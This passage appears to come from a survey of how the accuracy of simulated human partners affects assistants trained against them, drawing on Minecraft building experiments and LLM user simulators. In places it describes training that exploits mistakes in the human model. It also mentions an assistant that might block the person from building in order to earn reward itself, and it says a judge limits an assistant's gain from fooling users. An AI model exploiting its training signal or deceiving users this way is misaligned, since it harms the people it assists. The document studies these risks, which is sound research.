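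*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for chatbots that train with simulated users. This bound also grows with the square of the conversation's length if the error per turn stays the same. But it uses the average error over the conversations that a given assistant has with real users, whereas ε is the largest error in any situation. This is a weaker requirement, since the model can be badly wrong about situations that never arise. It is also harder to check, because the average depends on the assistant. Researchers can't measure it from recordings of people playing together. They can measure it for a trained assistant only after people have used that assistant.

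For agents that train with a population, *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) gives a guarantee that applies if the person resembles any one of the partners. The person counts as resembling a partner only if, for every action, the person's probability divided by the partner's is within ε of 1. Over T steps, each possible game is then at least (1 − ε)^T times as likely with the person as with the partner. If rewards are never negative, the agent keeps at least that share of the return it gets with the partner. With ε at 0.01 and 400 steps, the guaranteed share is 1.8%.

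### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose that once in a 400-step building job, the assistant brings the builder a pane of glass. It can put the pane on the ground, which leads to a house worth 90 points. Or it can let go as the builder reaches out, which saves time and makes the house worth 100 points if the builder is already holding the pane. If the builder isn't, the glass shatters and the house is worth nothing.

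The human model gives the builder a 0.95 probability of gripping the pane in time, but the real builder wipes her hands first, and her probability is 0.2. The assistant learns to let go of the pane because doing so is worth 95 points with the model. With the real builder, letting go is worth only 20 points, so the assistant misses out on 70 of the 90 points it could have had. Yet if the model is exactly right on the other 399 steps, its average cross-entropy per step is only 0.005 nats above that of a perfect model.

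A second model is right about the glass but wrong about which footpath the builder takes. Two paths of equal length lead from the woodpile to the house, and the assistant uses neither. The builder chooses between them 40 times during the job and takes the eastern path 90% of the time, but the model gives that choice a probability of 10%. This error raises the average cross-entropy by 0.18 nats, about 37 times as much as the first model's mistake about the glass. It doesn't make the help worse, because the assistant should do the same things whichever path the builder takes. A designer who chose the model with the lower cross-entropy would therefore pick the first one, which leads to broken glass.

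Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, made this distinction precise. They call two partner policies strategically equivalent if both have the same set of best responses. A driver needs to know which side of the road other people drive on, but not where they are going. Drivers with different destinations can therefore be equivalent, but only if they keep to the same side.

They computed these groups of equivalent partners for some very short Overcooked games. In one, the cooks have seven steps to make a soup, and the onion must go into the pot exactly one step after the tomato. When the cooks can see each other, there are two groups, which differ in who fetches the onion. When the pot blocks their view, there are six groups, because each cook must also know in advance whether the tomato will go in on step 4, 5 or 6.

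An 11-step version of Coordination Ring had only one group. A cook who can see which way the partner goes round can respond perfectly without knowing anything about them beforehand. Lauffer and colleagues suggest this is why Fictitious Co-Play could work well with people without human data. However, their analysis of this kitchen covered only partners who play optimally in every situation, and it assumes the cook responds perfectly too. The self-play agents of 2019 collided with people in Coordination Ring even though they could see them.

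An error in the human model can change the assistant's best response and still do little harm. Suppose that option A earns 1 point unless the partner does D, and option B earns 1 point only if the partner does D. If the partner does D 51% of the time but the model gives D a probability of 49%, the assistant will choose the wrong option and lose only 0.02 points on average. The most damaging errors change the assistant's choice when that choice matters a lot. For example, the 2019 planner got stuck in loops, so one wrong prediction about the other cook's next step could ruin the rest of the game.

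The same problem affects models of physics. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) tested a planner that kept a pole balanced on a cart, using a network's predictions of how the cart and pole would move. The researchers searched for changes to the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would make the planner do worse without making the predictions worse. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the predictions became slightly more accurate on the test data. This shows that accurate models can be bad for planning, but not how often that happens by chance, since the researchers were looking for a harmful change. They also compared 1,000 ordinary models of the cart and found no clear relation between accuracy and reward when they measured accuracy across all possible situations. The relation was clearer when they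 measured accuracy on data from expert play.

The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that later research has often found the same lack of correlation. As one remedy, Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight in training to situations close to those on the best path through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path beforehand, which for an assistant would mean already knowing what good help looks like.

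### Wrong conclusions about the goal

In a full assistance game, the assistant also uses the human model to work out what the person wants, so an error in the model can lead the assistant to infer the wrong goal even when the person's next move is easy to predict. The harm depends on how differently people behave when they have different goals.

Suppose that in the model a builder picks up stone with probability 0.55 when the goal is a stone house and 0.50 when it is a wooden one. A real builder who wants a stone house picks up stone half the time, so the model is off by only 0.05. After 400 pickups, half of them stone, the assistant's belief in a stone house falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. If the model's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, and the builder picked up stone 55% of the time, the same 0.05 error would leave the assistant almost certain that the goal was a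 stone house.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied a program that records someone's actions and chooses the reward parameters θ that make those actions most likely under a model of that person. They proved that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a joystick, the model can be arbitrarily close to the person's behavior in every situation and still lead to a θ whose squared error is more than half the largest possible value.

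The proof uses an artificial person whose probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the recording. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice and give a second, more hopeful result. Under an assumption about how behaviour changes with θ, the expected squared error is at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence between person and model

where the average covers the situations the person actually meets. Here, a better model does guarantee a better limit on the error. The constant c is small when changing the goal barely changes what people do, as in the builder example, and the limit is then loose.

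The assumption roughly means that an action which has become less likely as a parameter rises can't later become more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails. But small errors in the model did not produce large errors in θ in their experiments with grid worlds and Lunar Lander, which included data from real people. They measured the error in θ itself because in some environments even a small mistake about what someone wants leads to very bad help.

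### How training finds the model's mistakes

An assistant's score with the human model is its true score with the person plus an error. Training selects the assistants that score highest with the model, so it favours those with positive errors.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate assistants. Their scores with the person are normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the human model adds an independent error with the same standard deviation to each. On average, the candidate that scores highest with the model will score about 14.6 with the model and 12.3 with the person. The candidate that is best with the person would score about 13.2.

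Reinforcement learning does more than pick from a list, because it can steer the game towards situations where the human model is wrong. In the earlier example, the clone put down its onion when the assistant blocked a corridor. Nobody in the recordings blocked the corridor, so this mistake would not lower the clone's measured accuracy, but the trained assistant might spend half the game blocking the corridor.

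*LOGIGEN* (2026) provides some direct evidence from chatbots that train with simulated users. It trained two agents with the same language model playing the user. For one agent, the simulated user nearly always gave its most likely reply, and for the other, the user's replies varied more. The first agent's reward rose faster and ended higher during training, but the agent became worse at the real task.

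Wang and colleagues found that training a chatbot with a simulated user can make it worse at document editing. They scored the chatbot by how closely the final document's wording matched a target text. Its score fell from 32.2 to 26.1 after training with a language model that they had simply told to act as a user. They attribute the drop to the simulated user being too agreeable and accepting bad edits. When they first adjusted the simulated user to behave more realistically, training raised the score from 32.2 to 34.6. In a maths-tutoring task, however, training with even the unadjusted user raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%.

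Wang and colleagues trained the adjusted user on conversations in which a larger language model played the user, and they used that same larger model as the user in the final tests. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when the training partner differs from the test partner. It does not measure how close either is to a person, although Wang and colleagues describe the adjusted user as calibrated to human behaviour.

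In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one chatbot in the same way, changing only the simulated user, and tested them with 283 people. The copy trained with a role-playing language model earned more reward with that partner as training went on, but people preferred it to the untrained chatbot only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with a model fitted to real users' messages to the untrained chatbot 58% of the time. The first copy's gain was thus specific to its role-playing partner, though this doesn't prove that the chatbot was exploiting particular mistakes.

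### Help that the model gives no reason to learn

A human model can also be wrong because it leaves out something people can do. Suppose a builder is equally likely to want a stone house or a wooden one. The right house is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking the builder which they want takes time worth 1 point. If the builder answers, asking earns 9 points, while guessing earns 5 on average. But if the assistant trains with a model that never answers, it still has to guess after asking, so asking earns only 4 on average. Training will therefore teach the assistant not to ask, even if it asked at first.

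Other kinds of help also depend on how the person responds. An assistant could pause before knocking down a wall so that the person can object, but the pause wastes time if the human model never corrects the assistant. Showing the person what the assistant has understood so far is useful only if the person will then teach it what it has missed. Letting the person practise a difficult step won't improve their next attempt if the model never learns. The clone-trained agent that Carroll and colleagues built was limited in this way because its partner never adapted.

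These omissions are harder to notice than exploited mistakes. When an assistant has exploited a mistake, its score with people falls below its training score. In the example of the two houses, the trained assistant never asks anything, so the model's inability to answer never comes up. The assistant earns 5 points on average with real people, the same as in training, so comparing the two scores doesn't reveal that another assistant would have earned 9. The model could even be perfectly accurate in every situation that the trained assistant reaches.

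### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when a helper is wrong about how the human learns. Unlike in an ordinary assistance game, the human doesn't already know what the reward depends on and has to find out, like someone trying different ways of arranging a desk.

The task has four options, each of which gives 1 point with its own unknown probability and otherwise gives nothing. In each of 50 rounds, the human suggests an option to the helper, which then decides which option to take. The human sees which option the helper took and whether it gave a point. The helper never sees the result and has to infer it from what the human suggests next.

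The researchers used six simulated humans:

- The greedy learner suggests the option with the best average so far 90% of the time, and a random one otherwise.
- The win-stay learner suggests the last option again if it paid, and switches to a random other one if it didn't.
- The Thompson learner suggests each option with the probability that it is the best, given the payments so far.
- The optimistic learner favours options that might turn out to be good, with some randomness. Its strategy, called upper credible limit, comes from research on how people behave in such tasks.
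- The Gittins learner follows a strategy that is close to the best possible without help.
- The informed human knows the best option from the start, and suggests it 90% of the time.

For each of these, they used reinforcement learning to train a helper network with memory. They then tested every helper with every human. The table shows how many points the helper added over 50 rounds, compared with the human acting alone.

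| Actual human | Helper for greedy | Helper for win-stay | Helper for Thompson | Helper for optimistic | Helper for Gittins | Helper for informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
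| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

In 16 of the 30 mismatched pairs, the human would have done better alone. The helper trained for an informed human made four of the five learners worse off. But some helpers transferred well. The one trained for the greedy learner helped every human except the Gittins learner, which no helper improved, not even the one trained for it. In a few cases a mismatched helper did slightly better than the matching one, which suggests that the helpers had not quite learned the best responses.

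A helper that expects an informed human mistakenly treats every suggestion as new evidence about which option is best. If a good option happens to give no reward on the first try, a purely greedy human learner will go back to suggesting a safer, worse one. If the helper always takes whatever the human has suggested most often, it takes the worse option too, and neither has a reason to reconsider. Chan and colleagues proved that such a pair can stay stuck forever.

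The learner that gained most from help, win-stay, did poorly alone. Its suggestions reveal whether the last option gave a reward, because it suggests the same option again after a reward and switches otherwise. The helper can therefore infer every reward and play almost perfectly. With help, this learner fell 3.5 points short of always taking the best option, while the best unaided learner fell 3.2 short. Across 12 learning strategies, the more a human's first five suggestions revealed about the best option, the better the pair did (r = −.82 between this information and the shortfall). Designing help therefore requires a model of what people's actions reveal as well as how skilled they are.

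In another version, the helper goes first in each round and either chooses an option or lets the human choose. A helper trained with a learner first tries all the options so that the human can see their rewards, then lets the human choose for a while, and finally takes whichever option they seem to prefer. A helper trained with a human model that already knows the rewards skips the first stage because that model gains nothing from it, even though a real learner would.

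The humans in this study were all simple programs, and only what they had learned carried over between rounds. The experiment shows that the wrong model can make help harmful, but it doesn't show which of these learners real people resemble.

### When the human and the assistant both learn

An assistant could learn how to respond to a person during use instead of relying on a fixed human model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026) proves how well this can work in a simple repeated game. In each of T rounds, the human sees a preference θ and acts, the assistant sees the action but not θ and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the helper in the bandit study, the assistant sees its reward. The preference can change every round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins.

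The results also assume that the human uses a particular learning algorithm. In each round, the human computes a good pair of policies, one for each player, from all past preferences and then follows their own policy. The pair changes only rarely, which gives the assistant time to learn its policy from the rewards. The assistant, however, can use any algorithm that adapts to change at the best possible rate, and it needs to know only its own possible actions.

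The measure of success is regret, the difference between what the players earned and what they could have earned. Here it is

(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, so the players' reward is compared with 63% of the best pair's reward. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems thought to be hard.

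Ignoring logarithms, regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4). The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving its upper bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy through a series of actions, regret grows no faster than √T, and halving the bound takes only four times as many rounds. This is the best possible rate, but a new user won't have agreed on such a code.

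These guarantees apply only over very long periods. If each player has six actions and the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the first limit excludes no outcome until about ten trillion rounds have passed, and the second excludes none until several hundred million have. The algorithms may do far better in practice, but the paper reports no trials with people.

The proof does suggest that an assistant needs a real user whose behavior changes rarely. If the user's way of acting changes p times in T rounds, the limit on how much performance the assistant loses while adapting grows roughly with √(pT). The assistant can therefore learn easily from someone who settles into habits, but for someone who changes in every round, the limit grows as fast as T and guarantees nothing.

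Preferences that change in response to the assistant are a bigger problem. The paper shows that regret can grow in proportion to T if each new preference can depend on what the players have done so far. In one example, the human has three possible preferences but only two actions to signal them with. The best fixed pair of policies earns at least 2/3 of a point per round, but a sequence of preferences designed to defeat the learning players limits them to 1/2. Real people's preferences aren't designed that way, but they do change in response to the help people get, and the guarantees don't cover that case.

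## Eight human models compared in a Minecraft building task

The theoretical bounds on the harm from a wrong human model are too loose to help a designer choose a model for a particular task. To compare models by experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues built eight for one building task in Minecraft, trained an assistant with each, and tested one of the assistants with real people.

### The building task

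A person and an assistant build a house together in a world of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the goal house, which appears as a transparent blueprint laid over the world. At every step, each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The pair gains a point for every correct placement or removal and loses a point for every wrong one.

In assistance-game terms, θ is the goal house. There are about 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 goals. Some help requires little knowledge of θ. An assistant can dig a foundation once it has seen the outline, but it needs to know much more about the house to add decorations.

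The assistants were trained with AssistanceZero, an algorithm that chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search. The search uses a network that predicts the person's next action and the block that belongs in each position.

A good human model was of little use here without a suitable training algorithm. When Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO to train assistants with a clone as the partner, the best one built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero's assistant built 27% and cut the number of blocks the clone placed or broke from 200 to 158. The researchers think PPO mostly learned early on that placing and breaking blocks loses points, so its assistants did almost nothing. The best PPO assistant reached 7% only because it was rewarded solely for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building so it could place the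 blocks itself.

### The models and their data

Two of the human models learned to build alone, without using any recordings. One used PPO with an entropy bonus, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero.

The other six used recordings of five people building 18 houses. Four of the five had played Minecraft before. In nine recordings, the person built alone, with instructions to be quick and efficient. In the other nine, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint, and the two could not talk. The researchers trained one clone on the solo recordings, one on the assisted recordings and one on all 18. They then added tree search to each clone to make three piKL models, which favor high-scoring actions while staying close to what the clone would do.

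The table shows how well each model predicted people's actions, measured by cross-entropy (lower is better), and how much of a house it finished when building alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | Finished after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
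| Clone, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The PPO model predicted people's actions worse than chance. Its cross-entropy was 12.23, which means it typically gave the action a person took a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Guessing evenly among the game's little over 20,000 actions would have scored about 10. The best clone scored 1.89, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 7.

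Both reward-based models also built much faster than people, finishing about 80% of the house in the first three minutes, compared with 25% for people. Speed probably explains only part of their poor predictions. A builder can place the blocks in a huge number of orders that all earn about the same reward, so a model that settles on one order will often make confident but wrong predictions about someone who uses another. The AlphaZero model also lost 0.2 points whenever it did nothing, which taught it to avoid the pauses that people take.

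The clones, by contrast, predicted people well but built too slowly, finishing at most 71% of the house in 20 minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. But the clones were already well behind after three minutes, so they may also have paused too much from the start.

Training on more data improved predictions more than training only on data that matched the situation. The clone trained on all 18 recordings predicted solo builders better than the clone trained on only the nine solo recordings, and assisted builders better than the clone trained on only the nine assisted recordings.

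### Getting more from 18 recordings

The researchers removed parts of the best clone one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Version of the clone | Cross-entropy, people alone | Finished after 3 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Without shuffled block types | 2.41 | 10% | 62% |
| Without dropout | 2.56 | 8% | 49% |
| Without memory | 2.13 | 12% | 70% |
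| Without the previous action as input | 2.40 | 12% | 71% |

Shuffling the block types randomly swaps materials throughout a recorded situation, so the clone can also learn about wooden walls from a recording of someone building a stone one. Dropout randomly switches off part of the network at each training step, here 70% of the units in the affected layers, which makes the recordings harder to memorise. Both techniques are common when data are scarce, and removing either one made the clone worse at predicting people and at building.

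Removing the memory or the previous action also made predictions worse, but it hardly changed how much the clone built. Two clones whose cross-entropy differed by half a nat finished the same share of the house. Perhaps the memory and the previous action mainly help a clone predict that someone who is walking will keep walking.

### Choosing how much search to add

The constant c_puct controls how closely a piKL model follows its clone. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values with the clone trained on all the data.

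| Model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | Finished after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_puct = 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 39% | 82% | 92% |
| c_puct = 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| c_puct = 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 21% | 65% | 88% |
| Clone without search | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| People | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

At 50, the model predicted solo builders almost as well as the clone did and finished 88% of the house instead of 71%. At 10, it started much faster than people and predicted them much less accurately. The researchers chose 30 because the model then predicted people fairly well and built at about their speed. The close match in speed is therefore partly a result of the tuning, so it should not count as separate evidence that the model is realistic.

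In chess and Go, a moderate amount of search had improved predictions of people's moves. In Minecraft, every amount the researchers tried made predictions worse, though only slightly when c_puct was 30 or 50. Copying a visible blueprint may require less looking ahead than chess does, which would make search less useful for predicting what people do.

Search also hurt predictions more when people had a helper. Adding it raised the cross-entropy of the three clones by 0.07 to 0.12 for people building alone, and by 0.21 to 0.23 for people building with a helper. A likely reason is that the piKL models plan as though their partner will never do anything. If the assistant is halfway through the roof, a person might start on the windows and leave the rest of the roof to the assistant. The search finds no advantage in switching because it leaves out the assistant's future work.

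The simulated person can still react to the assistant, because it chooses each action from the current state of the house and two of the three clones learned partly or wholly from recordings of people working with a helper. But all of those people had the same helper, so the recordings show how they responded to only one style of help. The search never evaluates plans that involve waiting for the assistant or showing it what to do.

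### Trying every assistant with every model

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight, for 100 games per pair. A good assistant should let the simulated person finish at least as much of the house while placing and breaking fewer blocks. Suh and colleagues later ran a similar cross-test on chatbots.

Building alone, the eight models placed or broke a median of 241 blocks. Assistants trained with the reward-based models reduced the median only to 227 (PPO) and 212 (AlphaZero). Those trained with behavior-cloned models reduced it to between 190 and 204, and those trained with piKL models to between 176 and 182. The median share of the house finished varied much less, from 84% to 89% with the assistants and 87% without them.

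The assistants trained with reward-based models were clearly the worst by this measure. The assistant trained with the PPO model didn't help even that model, which placed or broke 401 blocks with the assistant and 389 without it. A partner that finishes most of the house in three minutes leaves an assistant little time to work out what the house looks like and little to do afterward.

The comparison between clones and piKL models is less straightforward. The following figures show how many blocks the simulated person placed or broke, averaged within each family of test partners.

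| Test partner | Alone | Assistants trained with reward-based models | Assistants trained with clones | Assistants trained with piKL models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based models | 454 | 387 | 458 | 385 |
| Clones | 189 | 185 | 163 | 165 |
| piKL models | 244 | 221 | 202 | 182 |

The piKL-trained assistants did better than the clone-trained ones only when the test partner was a piKL or reward-based model, not when it was a clone. The researchers report margins of error of about 3 blocks for tests of 1,000 games, which suggests margins of about 10 blocks for a single pairing of assistant and partner here, and less for these averages. The 20-block gap with piKL partners is therefore probably real, but the 2-block gap with clones could easily be chance.

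The overall ranking depends partly on which models were in the test. Three of the eight test partners were piKL models, which gave an advantage to assistants trained with similar partners. The results with reward-based partners are some evidence that the piKL-trained assistants also work better with unfamiliar partners, but these reward-based partners behaved very differently from people. The PPO model placed or broke more blocks with every assistant than alone, and more than 500 with each clone-trained assistant.

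Which kind of model to train with depends on whether real people are more like the clones or the piKL models. The clones are slightly closer by cross-entropy, but the piKL models are much closer in building speed. An assistant that trains with a clone gets used to a partner who leaves more than a quarter of the house unfinished. Avoiding that may well be worth a small loss in predictive accuracy, which fits the theoretical point that average accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness.

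Within each family, the model trained on all the data predicted people best, but the model trained only on assisted play produced the assistant with the lowest median. The medians differ by only 11 blocks for the clones and 6 for the piKL models, so these differences may not mean much. For their remaining experiments, the researchers used the assistant trained with the piKL model that was trained on all the data.

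### The study with people

For comparison, the researchers also built an assistant by imitation, in two stages modelled on how companies train chatbots. They had the best clone play 10,000 games, removed the blueprint from the recordings, and trained a network to predict the clone's actions. They then trained the network further to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the nine assisted recordings, testing 540 combinations of settings to find the best.

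In simulation, the imitation-trained assistant barely helped. It built about 3% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the piKL model placed or broke from 245 to 241. The AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and reduced the number to 179, but it had trained with this same piKL model, which gave it an advantage in this test.

Sixteen people then took part in a within-subjects study. Each participant had a different house and built it once for practice, then four more times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human player. The order of these four conditions varied between participants so that practice would not favour one of them. The participants knew nothing about the assistants, not even whether they differed. Laidlaw and colleagues note that none of the assistants, including the human expert, had seen the houses before.

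| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating, from 1 to 5 (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| Trained by AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone (p < .05). The test was one-sided, checking only for a reduction, which makes significance easier to reach. Using fewer blocks also doesn't mean that people finished sooner. The difference in ratings between the two trained assistants is more convincing because their confidence intervals are far apart.

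Participants were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. In one game, it built the stone walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. In another game, after someone dug the outline of a foundation, the assistant dug out the inside.

The assistant could learn to respond to corrections even though its simulated partner never tried to teach it. Breaking a wrong block earns a point, so the piKL model has a reason to do it whether or not the assistant is watching. A broken block was therefore good evidence of a mistake, both in training and with real people. An assistant trained this way would probably be worse at understanding signals that earn no points, such as standing beside a wall to draw attention to it.

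The study supports the whole method of training an assistant with a piKL partner, but it can't show how much the choice of human model contributed, because people never played with the assistants trained with the other seven models. The imitation-trained assistant differed in its training algorithm as well as its use of human data, so its low rating doesn't show that a clone makes a poor training partner. An assistant trained by AssistanceZero with the best clone might have done just as well with people.

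With only 16 participants, even a fairly large difference between two good assistants could have gone unnoticed. The participants had also built their house at least once before the assistants joined, so the study doesn't show how much the assistants would help someone building a house for the first time.

The task also unusually favoured the piKL model because everyone had an exact blueprint and the reward counted exactly the blocks in it. The search could therefore correct the clone's mistakes without misjudging what the person wanted. Someone designing a house as they go may break a correct block because they have changed their mind, and a simulated builder with a fixed blueprint gives the assistant no practice with such changes.

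## Language models as simulated users

Practice with humans is as scarce for chatbots that help people write essays or fix programs as it is for agents that cook or build. Developers have mostly trained chatbots on single replies, favouring whichever of two answers to a message people rate higher. This does little to reward a question whose benefit appears three messages later. Rewarding such questions requires simulating the rest of the conversation during training, usually with another language model as the user.

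### Chat as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues ended their Minecraft paper with a proposal for training chatbots through an assistance game. They did not test it, but they described its parts:

- The actions are messages. The user and the assistant take turns until the user ends the conversation, and the state is everything they have written so far.
- The hidden θ is a written description of a task, taken from a large collection. Only the simulated user sees it.
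- The human model is a language model prompted to act as a person with that task, perhaps with further training on real chats.
- The reward comes from a separate language model, the judge, which decides at the end whether the assistant completed the task.

For a coding assistant, θ could instead be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect two benefits. Asking clarifying questions can earn the assistant reward, because it doesn't know θ at the start. The assistant also gains little by fooling the user, because the judge compares the result with the task description. If some tests are hidden from the user, the assistant has a reason to fix bugs that the user would never notice.

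The protection against deception covers only what is in the description. If the task is "write a cover letter for a nursing job", the judge has no information showing that this applicant would rather not mention a two-year gap in employment.

### How CollabLLM rewards a reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had already trained a chatbot in much this way. Their method scores a reply by what it leads to:

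1. At some point in a conversation h, the chatbot writes a candidate reply m.
2. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to play a user with a goal g, continues the conversation with the chatbot for up to w more turns. The program does this several times.
3. The program scores each continued conversation and averages the scores.
4. Training makes replies with high averages more likely. One version compares pairs of replies and favours the better one, and another uses PPO.

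If f is the simulated continuation, the reward for a reply is

MR(m | h, g) = E_f[ S + E − min(λ · tokens, 1) ]

S measures success at the task, such as whether the code passes its tests. E is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. The last term penalises length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Suppose a request for code leaves out an important detail. If the chatbot guesses, the final code works 40% of the time. If it asks first, the code works 80% of the time, but the question adds 0.1 to the length penalty. If we ignore the engagement rating, the question scores −0.1 on its own because it contains no code. But when the score includes the turns that follow, asking averages 0.7 and guessing 0.4.

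The 0.7 figure assumes that the user can answer. If some users can't and the chatbot has to guess anyway, asking is worthwhile only when more than a quarter of users know the answer. A simulated user that has the full task in its prompt can nearly always answer, so training with it may teach a chatbot to ask too often.

Wu and colleagues took a chatbot trained on coding conversations and tested it on questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

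In simulated conversations, the trained chatbot did better than the same model merely instructed to ask questions. Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by 18.5% on average, but this is relative to low starting scores. On hard maths problems, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

Next, 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants, without knowing which. The trained chatbot raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Of those who used it, 57% rated their document 9 or above out of 10, compared with 39% for the original. People took longest with the model that was only instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it repeated questions.

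The study shows that practice with a simulated user can produce a chatbot that people prefer. It doesn't show how realistic that user has to be, since all the training used the same simulated user. Suh and colleagues modelled their user study on this one, but their participants did not prefer the chatbot trained with a role-playing user to the untrained one. The difference has several possible explanations, since their chatbot was smaller, with 3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, and its reward came entirely from language-model judges.

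### Why a prompted assistant makes an idealised user

Post-training turns models like GPT-4o-mini from general predictors of text into assistants that give complete, orderly and agreeable answers. People asking for help instead type as little as they can, leave things out, and add requirements as they think of them. If a simulated user states the whole task in its first message, it reveals θ, and the assistant only has to follow instructions.

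Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested how well assistant models prompted to act as users stay in that role. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question 61% of the time. In another test, the chatbot offers to help with something else, and GPT-4o dropped its original request 29% of the time. GPT-4o had been prompted to spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos.

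A more capable assistant did not reliably make a better simulated user. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of the six tests, including both of these.

### User models trained on real messages

Naous and colleagues trained a language model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation with an assistant. They used about 384,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised the user's goal in each conversation, leaving out the details. The model learned to predict each user message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a stop signal where the real user had left.

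Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b to predict a user's messages from a summary of what the user wanted, which is behavior cloning with messages as the actions. The summaries were needed to direct the model to a particular task, but they had to be vague because a model given every detail tends to repeat the details. Starting from a model that had not been post-trained gave better predictions. On a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8b had a cross-entropy of about 2.0 nats per token, compared with 3.0 for the better of two prompted Llama assistants.

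| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not answer its own question | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeps to its original request | 71% | 95% | – |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1 score, 100 is perfect) | 1 | 64 | – |
| AI-text detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |

Naous and colleagues found that an assistant's score depended heavily on which model simulated the user. On 65 maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

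The paper presents the lower score as more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so the score with human users is unknown. UserLM-8b also invented requirements, such as a particular function name, far more often than GPT-4o did (44% against 1% on the paper's measure). Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the simulated user described the wrong task.

### Simulated and real users on the same tasks

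Two 2026 studies replaced the simulated user with people in τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests by looking up and changing records. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people per task. They then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulated users.

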